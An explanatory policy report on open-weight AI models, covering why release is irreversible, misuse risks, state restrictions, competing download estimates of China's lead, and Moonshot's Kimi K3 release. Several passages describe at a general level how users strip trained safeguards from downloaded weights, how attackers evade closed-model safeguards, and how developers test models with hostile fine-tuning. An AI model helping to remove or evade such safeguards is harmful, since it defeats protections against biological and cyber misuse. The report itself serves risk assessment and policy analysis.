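# Open-weight AI models and competition between states: China's lead, national policies and the prospects for a joint restriction

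## What open-weight models are and why release cannot be undone

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets users reach the model only through a website, an app or an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers.

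Most of the capable open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese. The opinion article *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Governments now promote the release of weights, restrict it or threaten to punish it, for a mix of security and commercial reasons.

People who download a model can do things that users of a closed service cannot. They can run it offline, as often as they like, and study its internal computations. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on data they choose, for example to improve its legal drafting or its command of a minority language. They can also rename the model and pass it on, with or without changes. Because they may not say where a renamed copy came from, researchers are still working on ways to tell whether one model descends from another. Their hardware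 limits what they can do, since some open-weight models run on a personal device but others need specialised machines.

Much of this description follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a survey that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations.

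Developers of open-weight models usually keep the training data and training code private. Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer "open-weight" to the more common "open source", a software term that implies access to the source material and few conditions on use. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. The omission matters most to scientists. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* argues that outsiders need a model's data, code and intermediate versions to reproduce results or check a developer's safety claims. Ai2, an American non-profit institute, has a stake in the argument because it builds models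 that come with all of these, but its point about reproduction is hard to dispute.

### From closed service to full openness

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven degrees of access that developers can choose from, ranging from a model that outsiders cannot use to one whose weights, data and code anyone may download and use without restriction.

Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed service. Customers pay for the text they send and receive, and the weights stay with the company.

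The Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then admitted more users and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and it relies on Z.AI's own release statement. A developer can also restrict access without later publishing the weights. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected users because of its cyber capabilities, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026).

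The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3. Ai2 made Olmo 3 fully open by also releasing its training data, code, training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. That newsletter gives the Olmo team's own account, but The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* describes the release the same way from outside the team and adds that the training set contains about six trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The team concedes that these are not huge models, and none of the largest systems has so far been fully open.

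For a government, the step that counts is the publication of the weights. Before it, the developer can still change its mind.

### Why the developer cannot take a model back

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot reverse the release, because each download is a complete working copy. If a company later discovers that its model is more dangerous than it thought, it can delete the files from its own page, and hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove other copies. Bengio and colleagues regard such removal as a significant barrier for casual users. Determined users can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, similarly advises developers in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) that halting downloads can slow the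 spread of a harmful model, and that a safer replacement may make it obsolete sooner. Both measures reduce the number of new users, but anyone who already has the model can keep using it.

Releasing a model's weights also makes its flaws harder to fix. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version, which people who have built products on the old one might not adopt.

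A company that runs a closed service can watch for patterns of abuse and ban accounts. Once people run the weights on their own machines, the developer cannot observe misuse or trace it to a source, as Tse and colleagues write. A government investigating misuse therefore has no company whose records it could demand.

Safeguards are the most disputed issue. Developers train a closed model to refuse harmful requests and surround it with filters and monitoring. The filters and monitoring work only while the developer controls access, and anyone who runs the weights privately can leave them out. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but users can undo them by altering the model. Few people need the skill to do this because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one competent team can strip a model of its safeguards and republish it for everyone else.

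Some open-weight models have few effective safeguards to remove. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 together in 2026, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block the development of software exploits or offensive cyber operations. In the same tests, the model performed well below the leading American closed models on such tasks.

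Closed models are not secure either. Bengio and colleagues find that attackers still get past their safeguards at a high rate, and that anyone who stole a closed model's weights could remove its protections, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed public case of such theft. When an attacker gets past the safeguards of a closed model, its developer can at least respond by changing the filters, closing the account or withdrawing the model.

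No current method makes the safeguards of an open-weight model permanent. One partial remedy that survives release is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI, with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found this more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. AISI reports no significant loss of performance, but Bengio and colleagues caution that the method may also affect useful capabilities. Tse and colleagues note that it does not help when a user supplies the missing knowledge, for instance by connecting the model to a document store.

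### The benefits claimed and the harms feared

Lower cost is the benefit that buyers notice first. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the prices of pairs of models on security tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50 per task, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are advertised prices for hosted use, and a buyer who runs the open-weight model on its own hardware will have different costs.

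Privacy and local control matter more to some users than price. A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model in its own building, so that no data goes back to the provider. The provider also cannot change or discontinue that copy, so the user does not have to rely on one supplier. This independence is probably the strongest attraction of open weights for a government that worries about depending on a foreign company, though the country still depends on someone abroad to train the next version.

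Researchers also benefit, because some work on how models reason internally can't be done through an API. AISI relies on open weights for part of its safety research. Because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, Bengio and colleagues consider open weights critical for poorer countries to take part in AI development at all. Tse and colleagues add that security teams can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own infrastructure to find and repair weaknesses.

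The feared harms are mainly biological and cyber misuse. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If those companies had published the weights, users could have removed the safeguards.

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it prepared to publish its gpt-oss models. It first fine-tuned them as a hostile user might, to test how dangerous they could become. Bengio and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that the altered models stayed below its threshold for high capability. Zhang draws a more worrying lesson from the same study. On a test of practical biological knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and OpenAI accepted that release could add some new biological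 risk. Both readings are fair, and the difference between them shows how much the assessment of a model's risk depends on where the developer sets its threshold.

Specialised biological AI models are often more open than general language models. According to BISI's commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards.

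Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and groups associated with states already use AI in their cyber operations. AISI is concerned about how soon such people will be able to get today's best capabilities without restrictions, which it put at four to seven months in July 2026. Open weights also help defenders, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Zhang cites early polling of experts that leans towards attackers gaining more, at least in the short term. Most of the evidence comes from tests of what models can do. There are fewer records of attacks using downloaded weights, but this is only mildly reassuring because nobody can monitor private use.

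Whether the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the added risk depends on the model. Bengio and colleagues say they may for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement without limiting it to those models, in a document about the most capable models, where the limit matters most. Their framework does partly make up for this by asking developers to set lower danger thresholds for open releases than for closed ones. But Z.AI publishes open-weight models, and the original wording from Bengio and colleagues is worth checking.

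People often judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. A model that only matches what people can download elsewhere adds little. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate into a large risk even if each looks acceptable. The measure is also awkward for governments because the marginal risk of a release in one country depends on what developers in other countries have already published.

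### Four things a state can restrict

A government that wants to limit these harms, or to deny an advantage to a rival, can act on four different things.

| What the state restricts | What the rule does | What remains available |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Forbids developers under its jurisdiction to post weights for general download, or makes them obtain permission first | Copies that people already hold, and models from developers elsewhere |
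| Transferring weights to a named recipient | Requires a licence before a company sends weights to a particular foreign person, firm or country | Weights on public download, unless the rule treats publication as a transfer |
| Using a model at home | Bars public agencies, contractors or companies from running certain models | The same model abroad, and copies that people run in private |
| The inputs needed for training | Limits the supply of chips, chipmaking equipment or other models' outputs | Models that developers have already trained, and substitutes for the missing inputs |

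Public argument often confuses bans on use, licences for transfers and restrictions on publication, although their effects differ greatly. A ministry that bans a foreign model from its own offices does not reduce the number of people abroad who can run it. A licence for transfers works when there is a buyer to check, but a public download has no particular buyer. Only a restriction on publication keeps weights from the general public, and it has to come before the release.

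A state can also restrict the inputs for training models while its companies publish the trained weights. In October 2022 the United States imposed export controls on chipmaking equipment and on the most powerful chips for training language models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that many Chinese developers at first built their models on Llama, whose weights the American company Meta had published. Within a little over two years of the controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a reasoning model that startled investors around the world. The published weights worked against the chip controls. DeepSeek's release does not prove that the controls failed, because Chinese developers might have moved faster without them.

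Hedlin opposes an American ban on open-weight models because he expects Chinese models with fewer safeguards to spread in their place. He is arguing for a large federal programme to fund American open models, and he takes for granted that the replacements would be more dangerous. His basic point does not depend on that assumption. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) states more generally that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable one. Another country's published weights are a cheap alternative, though they may be a poor substitute if the withheld model is much stronger. What, then, does one state gain by restricting open weights when others continue to publish them?

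## Which countries make open-weight models and whose are used

What a state gains by restricting its own open-weight models depends on who makes such models and whose models people use. Chinese companies lead in total downloads, in the number of new models that other developers build from theirs, and in the size and capability of their best open releases. However, the strongest AI models overall are American and closed, and American open models remain the most downloaded in several size classes. Europe led in early 2024, mainly because of the French company Mistral AI, but its share is now small.

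The size of China's lead is less clear. Estimates of the country's share of downloads range from 17% to 56%, even though they all use records from the same website, Hugging Face.

### Why estimates of China's share differ

The highest estimate comes from a count of language models only. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent models released since ChatGPT and sorted them by the country where each developer is headquartered. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. The data were first used to argue for Lambert's ATOM Project, which wants more investment in American open models, so a large Chinese lead helps his argument. However, other counts also put China ahead.

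Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the download records up to July 2025 but not from later ones. China's lead in downloads grew from 23 million in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026, so almost all of it built up in the uncorrected period. Some of the growth may be automated traffic.

Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most downloads of Chinese models. It had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about 82% of the Chinese total and more than all the American models together. The other Chinese developers combined had about 210 million, less than half of the 476 million for Meta's Llama. Outside Alibaba, Chinese and American developers are closer. DeepSeek gained 118 million downloads after July 2025, and OpenAI gained 79 million with a handful of models. Newer American efforts remain small. Nvidia had 31 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, and Ai2 had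 15 million.

Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads, according to Hugging Face's spring report on open models (2026). According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, the year ran from February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share was 36.5%. Hugging Face does not explain which models it counted, so its figure is hard to compare with others.

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a wider gap, with 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. It attributes these figures to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues. The figures match the study's online dashboard, while the paper itself reports 17.1% for China and 15.8% for the United States. Longpre and colleagues call the dashboard's results "slightly different", but the gap between the two countries is 16.3 percentage points in the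 dashboard and 1.3 in the paper.

| Source | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of about 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 (shares calculated from the totals) | 56% | 35% |
| The Decoder, from the dashboard | Downloads in 2025 of models less than a year old, with repeat downloads | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads from February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
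| Longpre and colleagues, from the paper | Downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, without same-day repeats | 17.1% | 15.8% |

Repeat downloads explain much of the difference between the dashboard and the paper. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, note that the dashboard uses public figures, which count every download by the same user. People download a model again to reuse it, and some may do so to push up its ranking. For their paper, Longpre and colleagues obtained Hugging Face's internal records, which count at most one download per user, model and day. Removing the repeats lowers both countries' shares and leaves China barely ahead. The share of downloads attributed to individual users and international online groups rises from 21% on the dashboard to 58% in the paper.

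Many of those users and groups repackage companies' models. The most popular account in the paper's ranking, lmstudio-community, has 16.4% of the downloads and publishes compressed versions that run on personal computers. The ranking counts downloads by the account that posted the file, so a compressed copy of a Qwen model counts towards the online community rather than China. The 17% figure therefore understates how much people use Chinese-made models, and the 44% figure probably overstates it.

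Excluding repeat downloads also changes the order within China. DeepSeek has 9.6% of downloads in the paper and Qwen has 4.6%. In Lambert and Brand's count, which includes repeats, Qwen had reached 325 million downloads by September 2025, while DeepSeek had only 128 million in January 2026. Much of Qwen's total seems to come from people and programs repeatedly downloading the same small models.

Each country's share also depends on which models and dates are counted. Longpre and colleagues include models for images, speech and video, and they count a download only if the model is less than a year old, because old models attract so much automated traffic. Of the downloads they count from June 2020 to September 2025, 27.5% are of US models and 6.3% are of Chinese models. China's lead is too recent to show up in a total that covers all these years.

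### What a download count misses

A download does not show that anybody used the model, because software often fetches models automatically, for instance to test that a program still works after a change. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Whenever its tests run, they download OPT-125M, a small, old model that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

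The most extreme case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a tiny model that helps search engines compare sentences. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report, puts its downloads at 1.55 billion in seven months of 2026. That is more than all the Chinese language models in Lambert and Brand's study received in over two years. The summary also reports that 1.5% of the almost three million models on Hugging Face receive 99.2% of the downloads. None of the 25 most downloaded models dates from 2026, and thirteen date from 2022.

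Small models dominate these totals. Models with fewer than one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, have received 83% of all downloads on the site, while those with more than 100 billion have received 1%. Downloads are therefore a poor basis for judging policy on open weights, because governments worry mostly about the largest models. Qwen's lead, for example, comes partly from small models. In February 2026 six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as the entire ranges of Z.AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

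Lambert and Brand tried to correct for model size. They divided models into seven size classes and compared each new model's downloads with a benchmark, the tenth most downloaded model in its class at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 20 times its benchmark's downloads after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2, a far larger model, stayed below its own benchmark. Some Chinese models did very well. Z.AI's GLM-5 also reached 20 times its benchmark after a month, though it had fallen to seven times by the third month.

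Their list of total downloads for May 2026 is similarly mixed. Chinese models rank first in the two smallest size classes and in the largest, above 250 billion parameters, where DeepSeek-R1 leads. American models rank first in the four classes in between, with two versions of Llama 3.1 and the two gpt-oss models. China's lead in the overall total is therefore of little use to a company that wants a model for a single server, which would probably look in these middle classes.

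Downloads can also understate use. A cloud provider may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and a company may keep its own copy for years. People also get models from other hosts, including ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart of Hugging Face. Use inside China is probably the largest omission, and counting it would increase China's share. Lambert and Brand answer that other evidence of use follows the same trends as downloads. This is a good reason to trust the direction of the change, but it does not establish the exact size of the lead.

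### Derivatives, hosted use and scientific papers

Derivatives are better evidence of use, because adapting a model takes effort. Lambert and Brand identified them by the label developers on Hugging Face use to name the model they started from. They excluded simple repackaging and models with five downloads or fewer. Chinese models were the starting point for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Europe's share fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4%.

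Qwen accounts for nearly all of the Chinese share. Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times Meta's total. Developers published between 180 and 210 new ones each day in the first seven months of 2026. The steady pace suggests that they now choose Qwen by habit, whether or not Alibaba has just released a new model.

It is also hard to assign a model to one country when it is built on another country's model. According to The AI Wire, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American developers released in 2026 are built on Chinese models. These count as American when models are sorted by the developer's headquarters, although Chinese companies did the most expensive part of the training.

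OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies, records how much text each model processes. According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese models accounted for 2.8% of the text processed by open models on the service in late 2024 and 72.7% in January 2026. OpenRouter gave them figures for only the ten most used open models each month. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's data because the service has a limited user base and favours models that are hard to find elsewhere.

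Some changes in use appear in OpenRouter's traffic but not in download counts. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% of the traffic by January, without a matching rise in downloads. Users leave just as quickly. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, and DeepSeek's fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% the following January. Switching between large models on a hosted service is easy, so a high share in one month is weak evidence of dependence.

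In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the text of 21 million scientific articles and used trained classifiers to separate papers that use a language model from those that only mention one. His clearest results come from papers that rely on a single model family, since authors who test many models side by side are not really choosing between them. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of these single-family papers used an open-weight family, almost exactly the same share as used OpenAI's GPT models. Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices, and Qwen alone accounted for 49.9%.

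Much of this comes from researchers in China. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model. Papers with no visible link to China used open-weight models from elsewhere about twice as often (18.5%) as Chinese ones (9.2%). The classifiers make mistakes, and the balance may have changed since, because papers appear months after their authors choose a model. Still, the result fits Hugging Face's observation that people tend to use models from their own region, and it is the best reason to doubt that Chinese models have become the default everywhere.

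### Size and capability

Chinese companies release the largest open models. According to The AI Wire, the biggest Chinese release was larger than any American one in almost every month of 2026, and the largest release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. The investor Tunguz puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, at 2.8 trillion parameters and Inkling, released the same month by the American start-up Thinking Machines, at 975 billion. American companies publish many smaller models. The chipmakers AMD and Nvidia each released more than 200 in 2026, more than anyone else.

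A model's size is a poor guide to its quality or how much work went into it. The biggest open models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each piece of text. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, to train gpt-oss-120b. Its estimate for DeepSeek V3.2 is lower, at 4.2 × 10²⁴, although that model is several times larger.

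The leading Chinese open models are more capable than the American ones. Lambert and Brand date the change to December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 overtook the best American open model on Arena, a site where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The difference in capability has been smaller than the difference in adoption, as one would expect when users can choose freely, because a slightly better model can attract most of them.

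Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro, a closed OpenAI model, scored 159.4. Kimi K2.6, the Chinese open model, was therefore closer to GPT-5.5 Pro than to gpt-oss-120b, the American open model. Part of its lead over gpt-oss-120b is due to age, since gpt-oss-120b came out eight months earlier.

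The comparison predates Kimi K3 and Inkling, so for each, the table below gives the score of an older model from the same country. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Region | Main developers | Latest or most used open model | Parameters | Licence | Epoch score, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI, MiniMax, Xiaomi | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | No restrictions on its predecessor, Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 (Kimi K2.6) |
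| United States | OpenAI, Meta, Google, Nvidia, Ai2, IBM, Thinking Machines | Inkling (July 2026) | 975 billion | Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence | 140.8 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Europe | Mistral AI, Hugging Face | Mistral 7B (2023), still the most downloaded | 7 billion | – | – |

South Korea is a smaller producer with a national programme. In February 2026, three of its models were among the most popular on Hugging Face at the same time.

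Chinese companies do not release all their models openly. Alibaba, whose open models people download most, keeps some of its stronger models closed, as its American competitors do. Epoch AI lists Qwen3.6 Plus and Qwen3-Max as available only through an API.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones in months, by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The average difference in score was eight points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and seven points. It describes the gap as having widened slightly, but the scores are too uncertain for a one-month change to mean much. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.6's true score could lie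 anywhere between 148 and 159.

An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the same method to an index from the company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51, which the closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60. When a closed model makes a big jump, the gap in points grows at once, while the lag in months grows only as time passes without an open model matching it. The 3.4-month figure also favours GLM-5.2 because it applies to the day the model was released.

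Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the group behind the WeirdML benchmark, compares results on public tests with results on tests whose questions are kept private. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This is probably in part because developers can prepare their models for public questions. Open models may score too low on the private tests, because some testers run them through outside hosts that may serve an inferior version. Even so, the four-month estimate of the lag is more likely to be too low than too high. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

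Cyber capabilities matter more to governments, and open models' estimated lag in them is somewhat longer. In July 2026, AISI put it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months previously, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI used both individual tasks and simulated computer networks, and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched older closed models. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months on its own set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI published the newest estimate in October 2026, putting the lag at six to seven months, with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the tests differ, so it does not prove that the gap has widened again.

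AISI regards the lag between open and closed models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. The open models that led in cyber tests by AISI and Epoch AI are all Chinese. The time defenders have therefore depends largely on how quickly Chinese companies catch up with the best closed models and whether they keep releasing their models' weights.

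## Kimi K3 and the reasons Chinese companies release weights

Whether Chinese companies keep releasing weights depends on why they release them now. The evidence suggests they do so mainly for business reasons. A company that is little known abroad and has too few chips to serve many customers can gain more by giving its model away than by keeping it private. The Chinese government encourages the practice, but companies began it at different times, and Moonshot AI has already started charging for part of what it once gave away.

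### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. For the first eleven days, people could use the model only through Moonshot's own apps and API. The company promised in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* to release the weights by 27 July, and did so. It also published a technical report and some of its infrastructure software, but not its complete training data, as Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* notes.

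K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at once, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, and few people own a machine that can run the model. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) warns that it barely fits on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and needs at least sixteen B200s. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, presumably for serving many users.

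Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. Fortune (2026) gives output prices of $4.40 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable. K3 is expensive for a Chinese model, but its output price is less than a third of that of its American rival, Fable.

Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that K3 came first on WebDev Arena, which ranks models on web development, and fourth on Artificial Analysis's general index. But on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, K3 scored 23.4, against 28.6 for Fable 5 and 32.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Government testers also found its cyber skills well below those of the best closed models.

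Moonshot could not meet the demand for K3. It stopped selling new subscriptions on 19 July, and many users noticed that K3 ran more slowly than American models, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026).

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. He also alleged that the company had gained access to banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the distillation charge. American companies disagreed about what to do. Digital Trends reports that an open letter of 24 July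 against sweeping restrictions on downloadable models grew from 25 corporate signatories to 50 within a day, including OpenAI and Google but not Amazon or Anthropic. Moonshot published the weights three days after the letter.

The licence is stricter than the one for Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025. Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that K2's licence required only very large products to display the model's name. The K3 licence keeps that rule and adds that a company selling access to the model as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million a year from any source. Moonshot AI exempts internal use from both rules, and a company that builds K3 into a particular feature of its own product doesn't need an agreement. The blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud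 company that resells models already exceeds it.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and according to Interconnected it attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. The search company Baidu also kept its models closed at first. Alibaba opened up earlier. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 100 open-weight models that the company released from its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024.

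DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 showed other Chinese companies that a little-known firm could win worldwide attention with a model that anyone could download. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. According to Stanford HAI, its release led Nvidia to lose more market value in one day than any company had before in US history. DeepSeek had used H800 chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. After R1, Baidu began publishing the weights of some of its flagship models. Z.AI and Moonshot, which had mixed open and closed releases, became more open, and MiniMax and Xiaomi also published large open-weight models.

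Chinese companies also had less American competition, as Meta's Llama lost its users on OpenRouter during 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K2 that July.

### Foreign users and outside developers

The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) explains openness as the strategy of "fast followers", who give up revenue to win trust abroad by publishing their weights and designs. Moonshot's history fits this well. Hardly anyone in the United States knew the company until programmers found its open models cheap and useful. Fortune reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, that the delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, and that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling. Open weights also let users run a model on their own computers and keep control of their data, which matters more when the developer is Chinese.

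However, Moonshot's models were also getting better, so openness can't be the only reason for the company's success. A 2026 report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer chose Chinese models. It names cost, customisation and near-frontier performance as the reasons American companies adopt them. Of these, customisation depends most directly on having the weights.

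Legal departments at American companies may also distrust Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found frequent references in American patents to Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost none to Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies mention the Chinese models in their papers. They suspect that legal review and political caution keep the names out of patents. Publication delays may explain part of the gap, because the US patent office normally publishes applications eighteen months after filing.

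Moonshot also gets a more tangible benefit from outside developers, who make K3 run faster. K3 relies on a new method for handling long texts, and Moonshot released fast software for part of that method. The vLLM team adapted the software for more types of chip. Shikhar Mishra, an independent programmer, then sped it up, and within a day vLLM had tested his improvements and added them to its own version. Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, trained a small helper model that drafts text for K3 to check, which raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second. Moonshot's competitors can also use this work, but Moonshot needs it more than most because it is short of chips.

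Outside developers also improve the models themselves, although K3 probably gains little from this. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 models that other developers had derived from them. The best derivatives often matched or beat the originals, partly because there were so many to choose from. Their advantage was greatest for models with fewer than ten billion parameters and shrank as model size increased. K3 is also so large that few developers can afford to fine-tune it.

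### Too few chips to serve everyone

Moonshot was already short of computing capacity before July. After it released Kimi K2.5 early in 2026, some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority access, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). A company with too little capacity turns paying customers away, but if it publishes the weights, other companies can serve those customers with their own chips.

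Moonshot promised to release K3's weights before it ran out of capacity in July, so that shortage did not cause the decision. But it could already learn from the earlier shortage and expect another. Other hosts can relieve a shortage by running Moonshot's models, but before K3 they could do so without paying, so Moonshot earned nothing directly. The new licence lets it collect a share.

Alibaba runs China's leading cloud business and can serve far more customers than Moonshot, Kimi's developer. It has sold its most advanced Qwen models only through that cloud, which is consistent with the idea that a lack of capacity pushes companies to release weights. But a comparison of two companies is weak evidence, and Alibaba may also keep these models on its cloud because it can sell other products to the customers who use them.

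### Competition inside China

Chinese companies watch one another at least as closely as they watch American ones. Three days after Moonshot introduced K3, Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 and promised to publish its weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* notes that this would be Alibaba's first open-weight release of the kind "in a while". The day after Alibaba's preview, Tencent extended a free trial of its Hy3 model.

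Investors treated K3 as a threat to other Chinese developers. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, lost more than 40% of its market value in Hong Kong over two trading days, and MiniMax lost about a quarter. Both falls came before Moonshot published the weights, so investors were reacting to the model's quality and the promise of open weights. It isn't possible to tell from the share prices how much each contributed.

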